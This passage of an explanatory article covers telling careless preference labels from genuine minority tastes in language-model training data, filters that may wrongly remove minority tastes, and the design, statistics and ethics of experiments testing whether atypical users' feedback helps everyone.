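|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated question | Answer often changes | Answer mostly stays the same | Answer mostly stays the same |
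| Other people's labels on the same pair | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
| The person's labels on other pairs | No pattern | A pattern that fits the taste | A pattern that fits the misreading |
| Written reason | Missing or doesn't fit the choice | Fits the choice | May reveal the misreading |
| Stated strength | Tells us little | May be strong | May be strong |
| Response time | Often short | Varies | Varies |

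A developer who knows which labels came from the same person can look for patterns in that person's choices without repeating any questions. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* with Community Alignment, the dataset of deliberately varied replies. They used a neural network to find features on which the replies differed, such as bullet points or an optimistic tone, and then estimated how much each feature influenced each annotator's choices.

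Annotators disagreed most, by far, on whether a reply should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this preference from up to 16 of a person's conversations slightly improved predictions of that person's other choices. Random clicks wouldn't produce this pattern, so it is good evidence that the minority preference is real.

Oesterling and colleagues similarly model each annotator's safety labels using a list of 483 concepts, such as ammunition. If a person's labels depend on what the user asked and not on how the chatbot replied, the person has probably misread the task. If the labels depend on the reply but the person gives some concepts unusual weight, the person may have different values or may have read a vague instruction differently. The researchers say these two causes are often hard to separate.

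### Asking people for their reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label whether one sentence in a MultiNLI pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and to explain each answer. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations without names and judged whether each one made sense.

The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations and rejected 221, while a majority of the other three annotators upheld 82.8% and rejected 332. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error only if none of the people who gave it still stands by their explanation. This rule is sensible for preferences too, since the person who expressed a preference is the best judge of whether it was a misclick.

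Peers can also be too lenient. In one item, annotators judged whether the statement that a newspaper insert might cost as little as five or six cents contradicted a price of up to $5. One annotator said that it did and later rejected their own explanation, but two of the other three annotators accepted it.

This procedure took each of the four annotators about 41 hours for 500 items, or about 20 minutes of combined work per item. Written reasons can also be unreliable because, as Oesterling and colleagues point out, people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. But they do carry some information. When Movva and colleagues checked 5,000 comparisons with written reasons, 60% of the reasons matched at least one feature their method had found in that comparison, against 33% for randomly chosen features.

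### Agreement, stated strength and response time

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested three cheaper signals on MultiPref, the dataset that contains the "s3v3n" and necklace prompts. They wanted to teach a reward model how strong each preference was. Their method ranks several comparisons by a signal of strength and trains the model to give the stronger ones larger gaps in score. For two comparisons with gaps $s_1$ and $s_2$, where the signal marks the first as stronger, training maximizes

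$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

With gaps of 2 and 1, this comes to 49%, but it falls to 22% if the gaps are reversed. For a single comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

The researchers compared the results with ordinary training on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, and averaged over 30 runs:

- **Agreement among the four annotators** raised accuracy by 3.0 points. It also matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer preference pairs.
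- **Stated strength** ("slightly" or "clearly" better) raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that people's reports of strength are noisy, and that too few comparisons had different strength labels to rank.
- **Response time** performed poorly, although faster answers often indicate stronger preferences. The annotators also had to fill in ratings and justifications, which probably obscured how long the choice itself took.

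Using annotator agreement in training teaches the model to distinguish less sharply between answers when people disagree, whether the dissenter misclicked or wanted something else. Its success therefore doesn't show that it identifies careless annotators. It helps on a benchmark with one right answer per question, but it treats a firm minority preference as a sign that the majority's preference is weak.

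Response time would be a risky way to detect carelessness even if annotators only had to choose between replies. Someone may click quickly because they saw at once which reply they liked, and someone who types with their eyes may be slow at everything.

How strongly people say they prefer a reply may be more useful for deciding which labels to trust. In the memory study, people chose the same reply again 74% of the time when they had called it "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, this difference could also be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their model only on strong preferences, which leaves out people with real but mild preferences.

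### Filters that can mistake taste for carelessness

Some developers remove examples on which annotators disagree strongly. Zhang and colleagues mention in *Diverging Preferences* that this was done for the original release of HelpSteer2, one of their two datasets. In the full data, 24% of the disagreements they examined involved errors in the replies, which annotators can miss or weigh differently. Far more involved differences over length. So a filter like this probably removes more differences in taste than annotators' mistakes.

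Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a filter for feedback from ordinary chatbot users, who have no obligation to read carefully. Each user compares a reply from a strong model with one from a weaker model. An attentive user should usually pick the stronger model's reply, while someone who clicks at random will pick it half the time. Cai and Li write the chance of picking the stronger model as

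$$\frac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \frac12\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model wins in the whole population, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. For one pair of models in their experiments, $\mu$ was 0.74. Here is how the formula would interpret four users:

| User | Picks the stronger model | Best-fitting attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive, typical taste | 74% | 1 |
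| Attentive half the time, typical taste | 62% | 0.5 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 0 |
| Attentive, usually prefers the weaker model | 30% | 0 |

If the weaker model writes short replies, the last user might just prefer them. Fitting this user's choices exactly would require an attentiveness of −0.83, which the formula doesn't allow. With enough comparisons, the method would give this person a lower probability of being attentive than someone who clicks at random, and would remove them first.

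This happens because Cai and Li assume that $\mu$ is the same for every user. They consider this a mild assumption when people ask about similar topics, but two people can ask the same question and prefer different answers. Where the assumption fails, they suggest clustering users or taking the prompts into account. They acknowledge that the formula can't always separate attention from taste if $\mu$ varies. Someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a $\mu$ of 0.6, or attentive only 20% of the time with a $\mu$ of 1.

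In tests with 400 simulated users, dropping the least attentive fifth raised the trained model's win rate over the untrained one by one to six points. But all the attentive choices came from a single reward model, so every attentive user had the same taste. The tests therefore couldn't reveal any harm to users with uncommon tastes.

A developer could reduce the problem by keeping users whose choices differ from chance in either direction. Someone who clicks at random would pick the stronger model 15 or fewer times out of 50 only about once in 300 tries, so a user who picks it that rarely is probably paying attention. This filter would still exclude attentive users who prefer each model about equally often.

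### When a method treats minority tastes as errors

Adaptive-DPO, a method for training image generators, deliberately reduces the influence of minority labels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, define these labels to include both annotation errors and "valid but niche preferences". To illustrate the second kind, they showed 25 people two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred the left one, and seven preferred the right one, which the dataset records as the winner.

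The method gives each pair a score $u = s \times c$ and multiplies its loss by $1/(1+k_1u)$. $c$ is high when the model disagrees with the label, and $s$ is high when the model's judgment of the pair fluctuates during training. With $k_1 = 10$, the paper's setting for the smaller of two generators, a pair with a score of 0.1 gets half its normal weight. The paper calls the two parts "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but the "annotators" are versions of the model saved during training. The method never uses data on which person made each choice, so it can't check whether someone disagrees with others consistently.

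To show that minority labels do harm, the researchers flipped some of the labels at random. The table gives scores from ImageReward, an automatic measure of what people generally prefer, for the smaller generator:

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO for images | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

Randomly flipped labels simulate errors rather than unusual tastes, so the decline shows only that errors do harm. The researchers acknowledge that real minority labels are distributed differently from random flips. The first row is more relevant because the original data presumably contain both errors and minority tastes, but it doesn't show which of the two the method was right to suppress. A measure of general preference would also hardly reflect a loss for the seven people who liked the picture on the right.

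A model's behavior during training may also not be a good guide to errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested several automatic ways of finding the labels that their annotators had later rejected. Established error-detection methods, including one based on training behavior, did much worse than GPT-4, which did worse than people.

### When the feedback is consistent but unwanted

Even if a developer could remove every careless label, some of the remaining preferences might be ones the developer doesn't want a model to learn. Movva and colleagues found an example in votes from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Of all the features they identified there, refusing a request had the largest effect, lowering a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points after they controlled for length. In many of these comparisons, one reply correctly refused a toxic request and the other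 produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe reply.

The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the comparisons in which this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Accuracy on the other questions, such as math and following instructions, didn't measurably change.

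Repeated questions and checks for agreement among voters probably wouldn't flag these votes, because the dislike of refusals was a strong pattern across the dataset, not a minority taste or random clicks. Reversing the labels goes further than discarding them, because it records these voters as wanting the opposite of what they chose. The result is an improvement by the benchmark's standard of safety, but not by the voters' own standard.

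Changing the labels may well be right, but it is a judgment about how a model should behave, not a correction of careless work. It can also have large effects. When Movva and colleagues reversed the same kind of label in LM Arena's chatbot ranking, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 rating points. Other annotators make the opposite judgment. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset about helpful and harmless replies, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 14 percentage points.

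## How would a developer test whether atypical feedback helps everyone?

Google's speech experiment came close to answering this question for one model, but it lacked a comparison. Tobin and colleagues added disordered speech but didn't try adding the same amount of typical speech instead. They already had so much typical speech that more of it would probably have changed little. A developer with 10,000 preference pairs can't assume that, and should train four versions of the model, or "arms":

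| Arm | Typical pairs | Atypical pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical only | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Added atypical | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Added typical | 11,000 | 0 | 11,000 |
| Replacement | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Spillover would appear in the scores of typical users, which the developer can compare in several ways:

- **Added atypical against typical only.** This shows whether typical users gain or lose when the developer adds the data. A gain might mean only that 11,000 pairs are better than 10,000.
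- **Added typical against typical only.** This shows how much typical users gain from more data of the usual kind.
- **Added atypical against added typical.** The totals are equal, so this isolates the effect of who supplied the extra 1,000 pairs. If atypical data are especially good for everyone, they should win here.
- **Replacement against typical only.** This shows what typical users gain or lose when the annotation budget is fixed.

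The arms should start from the same model and train for the same number of steps. The extra typical pairs should come from newly recruited people who get the same instructions, pay and consistency checks as the atypical users. Otherwise the result of the third comparison might come from differences in how carefully the two groups worked.

### Groups, splits and weights

The developer should assign people to groups before training, rather than group requests by whether the model gets them wrong. A model fails some requests by chance, and its results on those would look better after retraining on any data.

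The developer needs separate experiments for people who phrase things unusually and people who want something different. To find the first group, the developer can ask people whether they type with their eyes or write in a second language. Demographic labels are a poor guide to preferences, though. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) cites earlier findings that a person's past judgments predict their new ones better than such labels do. The developer should therefore form preference groups from people who consistently made the same kind of choice, and keep those choices out of the test.

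The developer then puts all of each person's data into only one of the training, validation and test sets, as in Google's experiment. The developer can use the validation set to compare several sampling weights for the atypical data. Each extra setting gives an arm another chance of a good result by luck, so the developer should try the same number of settings for the added-typical arm.

### Which checkpoint to keep

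Training produces a series of saved models, called checkpoints, and the rule for choosing one can matter as much as the data. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared selection rules on six datasets when nobody had labeled the groups. The checkpoint with the best overall accuracy had a worst-group accuracy averaging 15 points below the best available, with gaps ranging from two points on one dataset to 31 on another. Choosing by the accuracy of the worst class, such as "sick" or "healthy", left a gap of only 1.8 points.

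That shortcut doesn't work for preference pairs, which have no fixed classes, so the developer needs group labels in the validation set. Small groups also make the choice of checkpoint noisy. With 150 validation cases, a group's score has a standard error of about four points, and the best of 20 checkpoints will look better than it is, so the developer has to take the final scores from the separate test set.

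Training for a fixed length and choosing a checkpoint afterward is also safer than stopping when the validation score stops improving. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of selection rules changed substantially when the same rule also decided when to stop, and that no rule was best everywhere. The developer should select checkpoints in all four arms by average score, then repeat the comparison using worst-group score, because using different rules for different arms could make them differ even if their training data were identical.

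### Scoring against what people wanted

Using a language model to judge the replies would be cheap, but its errors are likely to be worst for the groups in question. Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 open models with human annotators on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. When the models were given no demographic information, their ratings were closest to those of White, college-educated annotators. Telling a model to judge as a member of a minority group tended to move its ratings further from that group's own.

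Model judges also have trouble recognizing whether a reply suits a particular person. In *APM* (2026), telling a model to write as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user, raised a judge's personalization score by 369%. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found that people considered personalized replies no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while model judges widely rated them better. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), 21 researchers rated the output of a research assistant tailored to them. Four model judges predicted the researchers' satisfaction no better than always guessing the more common answer.

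Test users should write down what they want before they see any replies. They should then mark whether each reply provides it, without knowing which arm the reply came from. For weights and checkpoints, where asking people every time would be impractical, the developer can reuse a stored set of choices and count how often the model favors the reply the user chose.

### How many test cases?

Suppose that typical users currently get what they want 75% of the time, and the developer wants to notice a fall to 74%. A common standard is 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real fall of this size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each arm has its own test cases, the number needed per arm is

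$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.74 \times 0.26)}{0.01^2} \approx 29{,}800$$

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket adds up how much results vary from case to case in each arm.

A paired test gives both arms the same cases and needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d - 0.01^2)}{0.01^2}$$

where $d$ is the share of cases on which exactly one of the two models succeeds:

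| Cases on which exactly one model succeeds | Test cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 7,800 |
| 20% | 15,700 |
| 38% (the models succeed independently) | 29,800 |

With 7,800 cases and a $d$ of 10%, the models' results differ on 780. A one-point fall means only the old model succeeds on 429 of these and only the new model succeeds on 351. The other 7,020 cases are ties. In an unpaired test, one arm might also happen to get harder cases, so the test has to be large enough to average that out.

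*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that pairing cut the required number of cases by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard. Standard calculators can underestimate this number. In one worked example that required 1,028 cases, a tempting adjustment for pairing gave 515 with three of five tools and formulas.

These figures assume independent cases, but 20 requests from one person aren't independent. The usual correction multiplies the number of cases by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of cases per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same person. With 20 cases per person and a $\rho$ of 0.05, 7,800 cases becomes about 15,300, from 765 people. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that correcting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

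Chance in training also affects the results, as it did for Byrd and Lipton's image networks. If the scores of repeated runs of one arm have a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, however many test cases there are. Averaging five runs per arm reduces that to about 0.3. The developer can also compare two groups of runs from the same arm, where any difference must be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check on two samples from one model.

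Four arms allow six pairwise comparisons, which raises the risk of a false alarm. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) recommends a single statistical model for all the arms, with corrections for pairing and multiple comparisons. If the developer names three comparisons in advance and divides the 5% false-alarm risk among them, the number of cases needed rises from 7,800 to about 10,500.

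### When "no significant decline" means little

With 500 paired cases and a $d$ of 10%, a test would miss a real one-point fall about nine times in ten. If the two arms had identical scores, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.8. A developer could therefore accurately report "no significant decline" even if typical users were noticeably worse off.

To show that typical users aren't worse off, the developer has to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, then check that the confidence interval rules out any larger loss. If the arms are equal, ruling out a one-point loss takes about 7,800 paired cases, and ruling out a half-point loss takes four times as many. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses this approach with a margin of two points in either direction. It tests for equivalence on 1,037 questions but not on the official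 exam's 77, which were too few.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends reporting confidence intervals for paired differences rather than relying on significance tests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A developer who wants to draw conclusions about future users needs to estimate the second, which has wider confidence intervals.

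### One set of results, several decisions

The results below are invented. They assume a population of 90% typical and 10% atypical users and a test large enough to make the differences reliable. The last row is a variant of the added-atypical arm that gives atypical pairs five times the weight.

| Arm | Typical users | Atypical users (worst-served) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical only | 75.0% | 50.0% | 72.5% |
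| Added atypical | 75.2% | 62.0% | 73.9% |
| Added typical | 76.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% |
| Replacement | 74.0% | 62.0% | 72.8% |
| Added atypical, extra weight | 73.0% | 66.0% | 72.3% |

Adding atypical data helped everyone here, but typical users would have gained five times as much from more typical data. The best choice depends on what the developer wants:

- For the highest average, add atypical data at normal weight.
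- For the worst-served group, add it with extra weight, even though the average falls below where it started.
- For typical users alone, add more typical data.
- If the budget is fixed at 10,000 pairs, replacement gives the better average, but nine in ten users belong to the group that loses a point.

Which option has the best average also depends on the share of atypical users. If they made up 5% of the population instead of 10%, adding typical data would give the best average, and replacement would lower the average instead of raising it.

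### What to ask of small groups

A test of spillover needs most of its cases from typical users, who are easy to find. Detecting the 12-point gain for atypical users in the table takes far fewer cases. If the models' results differ on 30% of the atypical users' cases, about 160 cases are enough, or roughly 300 if they come from 15 people and the same correction for repeated requests is applied. Using more people with fewer cases each would represent the group better.

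Even so, the work falls on a small number of people. If 50 atypical users supply the 1,000 training pairs, each must judge 20. Someone who types with their eyes at under ten words a minute would need more than an hour just to write 20 statements of 30 words about what they want. A developer can collect a pilot sample first to check whether all 1,000 pairs are necessary.

The developer should therefore pay by the hour, because a flat rate per task would give the slowest typists the lowest hourly wage. Partnership on AI's guidelines for data enrichment work, such as labeling, call for a pilot, clear instructions and communication, and pay above the local living wage. Balepur and colleagues paid $30–40 an hour and collected 1,044 judgments in about 32 hours of interviews. At that pace and pay, judging four replies to each of 15,300 cases from typical users would take about 1,850 hours and cost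 $55,000 to $74,000.

Rolf and colleagues warn that collecting data from specific groups can subject them to undue surveillance or bypass their consent. A label such as "types with their eyes" can reveal a medical condition. Park (2022), in *Making AI Inclusive*, treats all participation as labor and asks developers to address the power imbalance between themselves and participants. Partnership on AI's *Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement* describes active consent as asking people, letting them opt out and offering them compensation. The organization's newer *Guidance for Inclusive AI* is aimed at commercial teams and accepts that no single form of participation suits every project.

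Consent can also limit later use of the data. Google can't publish the Project Euphonia recordings because participants' written consent doesn't allow it, though participants can request their own recordings.

Before they agree, people should also know that the developer might not use their data in the final product. In the invented results, a developer who cares only about typical users would collect 1,000 pairs from atypical users and then release the model trained without those pairs.
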